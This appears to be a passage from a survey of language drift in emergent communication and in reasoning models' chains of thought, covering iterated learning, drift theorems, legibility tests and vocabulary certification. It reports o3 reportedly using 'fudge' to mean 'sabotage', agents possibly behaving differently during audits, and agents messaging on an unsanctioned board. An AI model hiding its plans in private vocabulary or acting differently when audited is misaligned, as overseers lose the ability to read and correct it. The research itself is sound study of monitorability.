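A language with one word for everything is the easiest to learn, and people come close to inventing one when learning is the only demand on them. In an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith, each participant learned made-up names for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds that the 27 names shrank to between two and five within ten generations. When the experimenters removed ambiguous names from what each new participant saw, about 16 names survived. In the reset games, the reward discourages ambiguous names in a similar way, because a speaker with one word for everything succeeds only by luck.

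Ease of learning and usefulness don't by themselves determine a language. Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020), in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, point out that what is learnable depends on the learner's biases. They trained 16 speakers and 16 listeners and, using an idea from Cogswell and colleagues, replaced a quarter of each group every 5,000 iterations. In one condition, the replacements were new networks of the same design. In another, they were variants of the designs that had learned fastest, so the networks could adapt to the language as well as the language to the networks. The second condition did better on all the researchers' measures, but nothing in this process favours a language that suits people.

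In *Searching for Structure* (2024), large language models learned artificial languages, used them in a referential game and passed them on to a new generation. The languages became easier for the models to learn but less human-like, even though the models had been trained on a great deal of human text. The languages developed very long signals and single signals that stood for several attributes. The paper suggests this may be partly because the models always produced their most probable next token.

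*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) compared artificial languages shaped by people, by language models, and by the two together. The models' vocabularies sometimes lost distinctions between labels, though both people and models could still understand the languages in context. One explanation the paper considers is that the models relied on patterns among the distractors that people didn't notice, which would be a private convention like the one about Jenny's ball.

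### Seeded iterated learning

In Kirby and colleagues' procedure, called iterated learning, each generation learns from the output of the one before. Researchers have mostly used it with networks to make new codes more regular, as in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) and *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025). Lu and colleagues adapted it to preserve a language the agents already have.

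Learners that start from random weights are the wrong choice for preserving English. Lu and colleagues cite a mathematical result about chains of ideal Bayesian learners, in which each generation learns from the one before. The distribution of languages that the chain ends up with depends on the learners' expectations before they see any data, not on the starting language. A chain of blank learners would therefore lose English however well the first generation knew it. According to a second result, the language probably stays close to the original if each student stays close to its teacher and the amount of training data grows slowly from one generation to the next. Networks aren't ideal Bayesian learners, so Lu and colleagues treat both results as guidance rather than proof.

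Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with a speaker and listener pretrained on human language. These are the first "students", and the loop then runs as follows:

1. Copy both students to make two teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for $k_1$ steps. They may drift during this time.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for the training examples, always choosing its most probable next word.
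4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages for $k_2$ steps.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener on the task with it for $k_2'$ steps.
6. Go back to step 1 with the updated students.

In the translation game, $k_1$ was 4,000, $k_2$ was 200 and $k_2'$ was 300. The student speaker is a version of the teacher from before its latest 4,000 steps of drift, and it has only 200 steps to copy what changed. It should pick up frequent, regular changes and miss rare or erratic ones. Lu and colleagues also tried going back to the original pretrained model in every generation, but then the task score soon stopped improving.

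In the artificial-language game, where the agents start with a language score of about 65%, seeded iterated learning ended with higher task and language scores than plain joint training or rehearsal (practice on the pretraining data during the game). All three methods solved the 30 training objects perfectly, so they differed only on new objects.

When $k_1$ was small, imitation kept interrupting the agents before they had learned much about the task, and when it was large, the teacher had already drifted by the time imitation began. A large $k_2$ did no harm as long as the student saw only the teacher's most probable messages, even though it gave the student time to copy everything. When the student imitated the teacher's full probability distribution instead, longer imitation lowered the language score. Part of the protection may therefore come from step 3, which discards the teacher's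 less probable wordings before the student sees them.

The next table gives the translation results, averaged over five runs. "Improbability" is the negative log-likelihood of the messages under an English language model, so lower is better. The last column shows how often an image-matching model picked the right picture out of 20 using the English message. The weight on the human text in rehearsal is $\alpha$.

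| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Improbability | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Joint, uncapped | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Rehearsal, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Rehearsal, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Rehearsal, $\alpha = 5$ | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

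Seeded iterated learning gave the best German score and kept the English score at its level after pretraining, although the agents saw no human English during the game. It beat rehearsal with $\alpha = 1$ by only about 1 point on German, and rehearsal did slightly better on English and on the pictures. Both methods scored far higher than plain joint training.

Twenty-two people also compared pairs of English translations. When they could see the French original, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from plain joint training 88% of the time, to the pretrained speaker's 60%, and to those from rehearsal 63%. Without the French, they preferred them to the pretrained speaker's only 41% of the time. With roughly 30 to 60 judgements per pairing, only the advantage over joint training is statistically significant. People preferred human translations to those from any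 of the speakers.

These results show that the method prevents much structural and semantic drift, but they are weaker evidence about pragmatic drift. A student can easily pick up a private usage that the teacher follows consistently, and in step 5 the student listener learns it with the correct answers supplied. If the teachers always used "Jenny has a ball" for the yellow one, a student could copy that in a few steps. Neither BLEU nor people's preferences between translations would reveal such a convention.

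### Adding human text to the loop

After imitation, the student's messages were usually more probable English than its teacher's, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that imitation filters out unstructured language. The student would also write more probable English if it had lost rarer words and constructions. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) credits seeded iterated learning with preserving pretrained language, but warns that networks that learn from other networks' output can gradually forget improbable events, a failure called model collapse.

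The follow-up study by Lu and colleagues found a sign of this when it measured the probability that each trained speaker assigned to human translations. Seeded iterated learning did much worse than rehearsal, so although its speaker wrote acceptable English, it modeled what people write less accurately. Rehearsal had the opposite weakness, in that its English score suddenly collapsed late in training.

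Supervised seeded iterated learning combines the two methods. The teachers learn the task with rehearsal, and the students only imitate them.

The German score was about the same as for the parent methods. The final English score was the highest of all, and it didn't collapse late in training. The gradients of the teacher's two losses didn't conflict as they had under rehearsal, perhaps because each new teacher starts from a student that hasn't fully learned to imitate the old one. The speaker gave human translations a higher probability than under plain seeded iterated learning, but a lower one than under rehearsal.

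Giving the human text to the teacher worked better than mixing it into the messages that the student imitates. Mixing made training unstable, and even the best mixture did worse. The researchers suspect that imitation can't smooth out irregular usage when the student has to copy two different styles at once.

### What each method costs

The hours in this table are for 200,000 steps of the translation game, which took 17 hours with plain joint training.

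| Method | What restarts or changes | Cost | Starts from human language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bowling | Listener restarts every 6,000 iterations | No extra updates, but success drops after each reset | No |
| Rita and colleagues | Listener restarts after each speaker update | About 50 to 250 listener updates per speaker update | No |
| Dagan and colleagues | A quarter of the agents every 5,000 iterations | A population of 32 agents | No |
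| Rehearsal | Nothing | 24 hours, plus human text | Yes |
| Seeded iterated learning | Student imitates a new teacher every few thousand steps | 18 hours | Yes |
| Supervised variant | The same, with human text for the teacher | 24 hours, plus human text | Yes |

Rita and colleagues say their resets take a lot of computation and suggest regularising the listener as a less demanding substitute. This gave most of the gain in generalisation that resetting did, but less than half of the gain in regularity. Seeded iterated learning added only an hour to training, because its imitation phases are short.

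The loop protects against drift only while it is running. Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary joint training. Each time, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

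## Language models that write for themselves or for each other

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and then reads them with the same weights to produce an answer, so training it on a reward changes the writer and the reader together. *RLP* (2025), a method for teaching models to reason during pretraining, also uses one network for both roles. The math is simplest when the reward depends only on the final answer.

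Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the chain of thought and $y^*$ for the correct answer. The expected reward and its gradient are then

$$J = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\left[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\right]}_{\text{writing}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\left[\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\right]}_{\text{reading}}$$

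The writing term makes the model more likely to write chains of thought that already lead it to the right answer. The reading term makes the right answer more likely after the chains the model already writes. A speaker and listener trained together depend on each other in the same way, but here both share the weights $\theta$.

Calling this co-adaptation is an interpretation that Sullivan and Koller don't make. The comparison is also imperfect. A listener in a signalling game can identify the target only from the message, whereas a reasoning model can see the question and could ignore its own chain of thought. The listener also usually learns from the correct answer after every round, but a reasoning model has to produce that answer before the reward can reinforce it.

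### What the three theorems establish

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the distance between a model and human language, averaged over questions:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z, y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P_{\text{human}}$ is the probability that people would write a given chain of thought and answer. Nobody can compute it, but the proofs only require that it exists. The distance is large when the model gives little probability to something people might well write, so drift includes loss of variety as well as loss of legibility. A model that always solved a problem with the same flawless English sentences would have infinite drift, because it would give every other wording zero probability.

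Theorem 1 shows that when training uses only the reward, any starting model can be updated repeatedly so that its drift exceeds any limit while its expected reward never falls. The proof mixes the starting model with a growing share of a second model, which always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. The theorem doesn't show that training would follow such a sequence of updates.

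Theorem 2 puts a finite limit on drift in supervised training, provided the model's fit to a fixed set of worked examples never gets worse. The limit depends on those examples and on the starting model. It could still be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data, and this ratio can be extremely large for texts hundreds of tokens long. Sullivan and Koller point out that a particular supervised run may drift more than a particular reward-trained one.

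Theorem 3 has the most worrying implication. For any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that developers can't make frontier models' reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance.

The theorem can hold even if the visible reasoning never changes, however. Suppose a model writes exactly the chains of thought that people write, and that people then give the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. If the model is right with probability $p$, its drift is

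$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{p} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{1-p}$$

This is 0 at $p = 0.9$, 0.14 at 0.99 and 0.37 at 0.999. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23, so the drift has no upper limit, although every word of the reasoning is still what a person would have written.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this possibility but argue that it still counts as drift. On a task that people find hard, human reasoning often leads to the wrong answer. A model that wrote the same reasoning and then answered correctly would be interpreting it differently from a person, much as in pragmatic drift. This argument seems right when the reasoning itself is wrong, but it is less convincing when the reasoning is sound and the model only makes fewer mistakes at the end. The theorem also doesn't specify how much reward is lost by capping drift. In the example, a drift of 0.37 is enough for 99.9% accuracy, and Sullivan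 and Koller say they haven't established how steeply reward depends on drift in practice.

### Thirty training runs

Sullivan and Koller used three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model both by reinforcement learning and by supervised learning on human-written solutions, with five random seeds for each method, for 30 runs in total.

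They then tested legibility as follows:

1. Take a chain of thought from a trained model and cut it off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
2. Show each partial chain, without the question, to three outside models of between half a billion and about a billion parameters.
3. Ask each outside model to predict the final answer.
4. Count how often this matches the answer the trained model gave, whether or not that answer was right.

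This resembles a test in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), one of the two studies whose designs Sullivan and Koller adapted. They subtracted the supervised models' legibility from the reward-trained models' at each cut and took the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means that reward training produced less legible reasoning than supervised training did. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method.

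| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Outside readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Outside readers, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Readers from other seeds, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Readers from other seeds, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

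The differences are probably smaller than the areas suggest. Readers can hardly guess the answer from the first half of a chain, so the curves should stay near zero there. Such a curve couldn't enclose an area of 0.56 if the horizontal axis ran from 0 to 0.9. The calculation therefore seems to use a spacing of one unit between neighbouring cuts. On that scale, −0.24 is an average gap of only 2 or 3 percentage points, with larger gaps at the later cuts.

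Differences in skill don't explain the Llama and Gemma results, since the gap with outside readers remained when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. Familiarity might explain part of the gap, because the supervised models imitate the dataset's own solutions and the outside readers may have seen many similar solutions in training. The test also can't distinguish obscure wording from information that comes late in the chain. A chain that restates the question at length before calculating anything gives its readers less to go on at each cut.

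In one example of the drift, grooming a dog costs $100 before a 30% discount. The reward-trained Llama model wrote "The cost of the dog is $100" before reaching the correct price, $70. In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more than Lily. The reward-trained Gemma model wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, then added 20 to reach the correct joint total of 120. The arithmetic works, but "Lily's total" can't have its ordinary meaning. Sullivan and Koller call these examples anecdotal, and small models also make many mistakes unrelated to drift.

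They also checked that the models were using their chains of thought. The probability a model assigned to its final answer generally rose as more of the chain was provided. When the researchers replaced the chain with one of similar length from another problem, that probability fell by about 0.9 in the reward-trained Qwen runs, 0.6 in the Llama runs and 0.4 in the Gemma runs. The answers therefore depended on the chain's content, as any explanation based on co-adaptation requires. The supervised Gemma checkpoints chosen for matched accuracy did not follow the general pattern of rising probability, so the matched Gemma comparison is the least reliable.

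The test with other seeds resembles an unfamiliar-partner test, because each reader had learned to interpret a different writer. If each run develops its own usages, readers from other runs should have trouble, and with Llama and Gemma they did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. But sloppier or less informative writing would also be harder for every reader, including one from another seed. Having each model and those from other seeds read the same partial chains by that model, again with the question hidden, would show whether it read its own writing better than they did.

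Qwen's large positive score partly reflects better readers. Its reward-trained runs were more accurate than its supervised ones, and the score fell from 0.56 to 0.39 when accuracy was matched.

### New tasks and new usages

Sullivan and Koller explain drift as a side effect of learning something new. Before training, the Qwen model already gave the right answer to about 61% of the problems, but in two thirds of those cases it went on to invent further questions, so its last answer was wrong. Most of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama started at 8% and Gemma at 3%, so they had to find ways to solve the problems, and their language changed along with their methods.

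The evidence for this pattern comes from three models and one dataset. Qwen was also larger than the others, and its pretraining may have included more mathematics. A stronger test would vary the novelty of the task while keeping the model fixed, which Sullivan and Koller didn't do.

Novelty and co-adaptation are compatible explanations, since novelty would determine when drift occurs and co-adaptation would be one way it happens. In the two-button game of Jacob and colleagues, agents that start out competent in English are rewarded for staying with it, while agents that start out weak can end up with another code. A model that can already solve a problem in ordinary English is like the competent agents. A model that almost never succeeds gets its early successes partly by accident, and the reward reinforces whatever wording and interpretation went with them.

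Reward pressure without co-adaptation could produce the same results, because a weak model has more to gain from any change that raises its score. To separate the two explanations, one could train a model to write the reasoning while a frozen copy of the starting model reads it and answers. If the reasoning drifted just as far, changes in the reader couldn't be the main cause. Sullivan and Koller did not include this condition.

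### Illegible reasoning in larger models

The models in these experiments are tiny, and their reasoning remained mostly readable. Large models have produced stranger examples. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning, found during an evaluation by the research organisation METR, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". They also cite Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who found that the reasoning of other frontier models contained text people can't read.

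Other cases look more like private vocabulary. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" in its reasoning to mean "sabotage". This resembles the use of "punk" for "child" in the translation game. A reader who took "fudge" in its ordinary sense could make sense of the sentence but would underestimate what the model was planning. The example doesn't show how the usage arose, because it includes no comparison between different kinds of training.

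The most cited study of illegible reasoning is less reliable than it first seemed. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) found nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Sullivan and Koller recount that removing these passages considerably reduced performance, which suggested that the models could use text that people could not understand.

One of Jose's experiments gave 100 difficult science questions to DeepSeek-R1, an openly released reasoning model, with three attempts at each. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning for illegibility. A post by the blogger nostalgebraist, *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, repeats this experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model:

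| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The figures for the original host are nostalgebraist's recount of Jose's data. Both hosts were supposed to be running the same trained model, so training can't explain the difference between their results. The original host had probably set up the model badly, since its answers were also wrong more often. The gap in error rates was largest for the questions with the least legible reasoning, at 78% for the original host and 48% for the new one.

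Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He still finds the tests of whether models use illegible text interesting. He also thinks his results for Qwen models may depend less on the host, though he isn't confident about this. Illegible text could also be less useful to a model than clear reasoning but more useful than no text.

Training settings are another possible cause. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes using rewards to train smaller models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. Several settings, especially a high sampling temperature, produced high accuracy together with nonsensical tokens. A high temperature makes a model choose improbable tokens more often. As in the signalling games, training also reinforces useless tokens in a successful message, so the model may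 learn to produce them. These tokens would look like a private code to an outside reader but would have no meaning.

A reward that ignores wording can also lead to reasoning that is easy to follow, rather than to drift away from human-like language. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a base model rewarded only for accuracy and correct formatting began to question itself and switch between perspectives, as people do in conversation. The tasks were an arithmetic game and identifying misinformation. One would expect such reasoning if ordinary language already contains useful ways of working through a problem.

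Milder drift affects how models write to their users. Sullivan and Koller give an example from a tool that translates the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. The tool turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge."

### Paying a model to stay in one language

DeepSeek first trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then tried adding legibility to the objective.

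For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first used supervised training on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

To measure the effect of this reward, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The language of the model's reasoning gradually became less consistent without the reward, but its consistency remained stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and made coding scores slightly worse.

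Sullivan and Koller cite this loss as consistent with Theorem 3. The support is weak because the loss was small, occurred in only one of the two subjects, and came from a much smaller model than DeepSeek-R1. They also doubt that language mixing is always drift, because bilingual people mix languages too.

The reward covers only a narrow part of legibility. It gives 0.95 to a chain with five Chinese words among 95 English ones, but 1 to the garbled "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages, and that smaller models trained on its output mixed them more than the models they started from. The limit in Theorem 2 depends on the training examples, and supervised training on another model's drifted reasoning can pass the drift on.

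The effect of language consistency on performance varies with the language. When the researchers in that study restricted reasoning to the Latin or Chinese script, performance improved on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason in the language of the question. When its developers removed the language-consistency reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English, which the person asking might not be able to read.

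### Separate models trained together

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained separate language models together and compared the drift caused by a fixed partner with the drift caused by a partner that is also learning. It is therefore still unknown whether the results from recurrent networks apply to teams of current language models.

So far, the case that they would carry over rests on argument. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes two pressures on agents trained to cooperate. If sending messages uses up resources, the agents will leave out any distinction that their partners don't need. Each agent's internal representations will also change to suit the messages it exchanges, so the pair may come to rely on distinctions that people have no concept for. A message could remain grammatical English while its effect on the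 receiving agent depended on something a human reader would miss.

Most of the evidence for these pressures comes from earlier experiments with small networks, including the French–English–German game. Present models start with far better English, which should protect it from drift on tasks where it already works. But they are also better at picking up subtle regularities in each other's messages, and developers are likely to train them together on tasks that are new to them. It is hard to predict which of these differences matters more.

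Agents can also become hard to follow without a private code. Pierucci and colleagues discuss the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They write that investigators were hindered by the volume of the material, about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long.

### Certifying shared words

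Schoenegger and colleagues propose checking agents' vocabulary before relying on it. Two agents look at the same events, and for each event they say whether a term such as "high-risk" applies, doesn't apply, or is neither clearly right nor wrong. A public ledger records every judgement. If the agents contradict each other rarely enough, the term joins a certified core, and the agents may use only core terms for decisions that require agreement.

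Let $k$ be the number of events on which both agents gave a definite judgement and $c$ the number of contradictions among them. The observed rate is $\hat p = c/k$. Since this could be low by luck, the procedure uses an upper confidence limit, the Wilson bound:

$$u = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2k} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k} + \dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{k}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. A term passes if $u$ is no higher than a chosen threshold and the agents gave enough definite judgements. With a threshold of 5%, a term needs at least 52 comparisons if there are no contradictions, and 87 if there is one.

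Schoenegger and colleagues state that the true contradiction rate of a certified term is below the threshold with at least 95% probability. This guarantee is approximate because it relies on the Wilson bound, which is an approximation. If the true rate is just over 5%, the chance of seeing no contradictions in 52 comparisons is $0.95^{52}$, or 6.9%, so an unsuitable term could pass slightly more often than stated. The guarantee also applies to each term separately, so a decision that depends on five terms could go wrong more often than any one of them.

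The researchers simulated two agents with six colour words. In each condition, they compared disagreement over all six words with disagreement over certified words only:

| Agents' usage | All words | Certified words | Average number certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same, with some noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different for some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Unrelated | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

When the agents' usage was unrelated, the procedure correctly certified no words in 95 of 100 runs, but this left the agents with no vocabulary for communicating. The procedure also rejected about a third of the words when the agents used them identically, presumably because of noise and the limited number of comparisons.

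Certificates can go out of date if one agent's usage changes. In another simulation, disagreement over certified words rose from 2.2% to 4.6% after such a change. Retesting the words on new events removed the affected word and brought disagreement back to about 2%. The researchers then restored some of the lost vocabulary by having one agent adopt the usage of the agent that had given more definite judgements about the word. In a content-moderation task with fine-tuned language models, certification cut disagreement by 51%.

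This method can detect differences between two agents, but it can miss a private convention that they share. If both apply "punk" to every picture of a child, the word will pass the test. A person could still notice the odd usage in the ledger, and the test could also include a person or an outside model. The convention about "Mike has a hat" would be harder to catch. Both agents would correctly judge that the sentence applies to each picture of Mike in a hat, and the test would not measure what they infer when a speaker chooses that sentence over another.

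Schoenegger and colleagues also assume that agents answer the test questions in line with how they actually use the terms. They list the risk that agents behave differently during an audit, so the method needs a separate safeguard against this.

### Learning to form conventions with people

A private convention is useful if the person who needs to understand it is one of the partners. People who repeatedly discuss the same objects soon shorten their descriptions, and *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* describes how to train a model to do this. The speaker, which is the only model that learns, produces four messages for each picture, and a listener model trained beforehand tries to identify the picture from each message. The speaker then learns to prefer the shortest successful message over those that failed or were longer.

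People then played as listeners, 65 of them with photographs and 60 with tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. Over a game with photographs, messages became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth time a photograph came up, people responded 52% faster to this speaker than to one that didn't adapt.

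In one game, the speaker stopped mentioning kites because two of the pictures contained them, so the word didn't help tell those pictures apart. The speaker mostly dropped words such as "the" and "of" and kept nouns, verbs and adjectives, as people do. It was never given examples of people forming conventions, although it was pretrained on human text.

The training objective had to reward both success and brevity. When the researchers rewarded success alone, accuracy was higher, but messages grew 7% longer during the game. When they rewarded brevity alone, a GPT-5-mini listener's accuracy fell almost to chance.

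In some of the earlier experiments, reward training against a fixed listener widened the gap between that listener and people, but here people benefited from the training. The listener was a 12-billion-parameter model pretrained on a large amount of human text, so its interpretations were probably closer to people's. The reward also depended only on whether the listener chose correctly, so the speaker earned nothing extra for making it more confident. The conventions formed during the conversation, and the human listener saw the correct picture after every guess, so they could learn the conventions too.

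*Shaping Shared Languages* provides related evidence from artificial languages. Languages that people and language models shaped together were more like those shaped by people alone than those shaped by models alone, in word length and number of distinct labels. The human partner in these games also had to learn and use the language, so communication would have failed if only the model could follow it.
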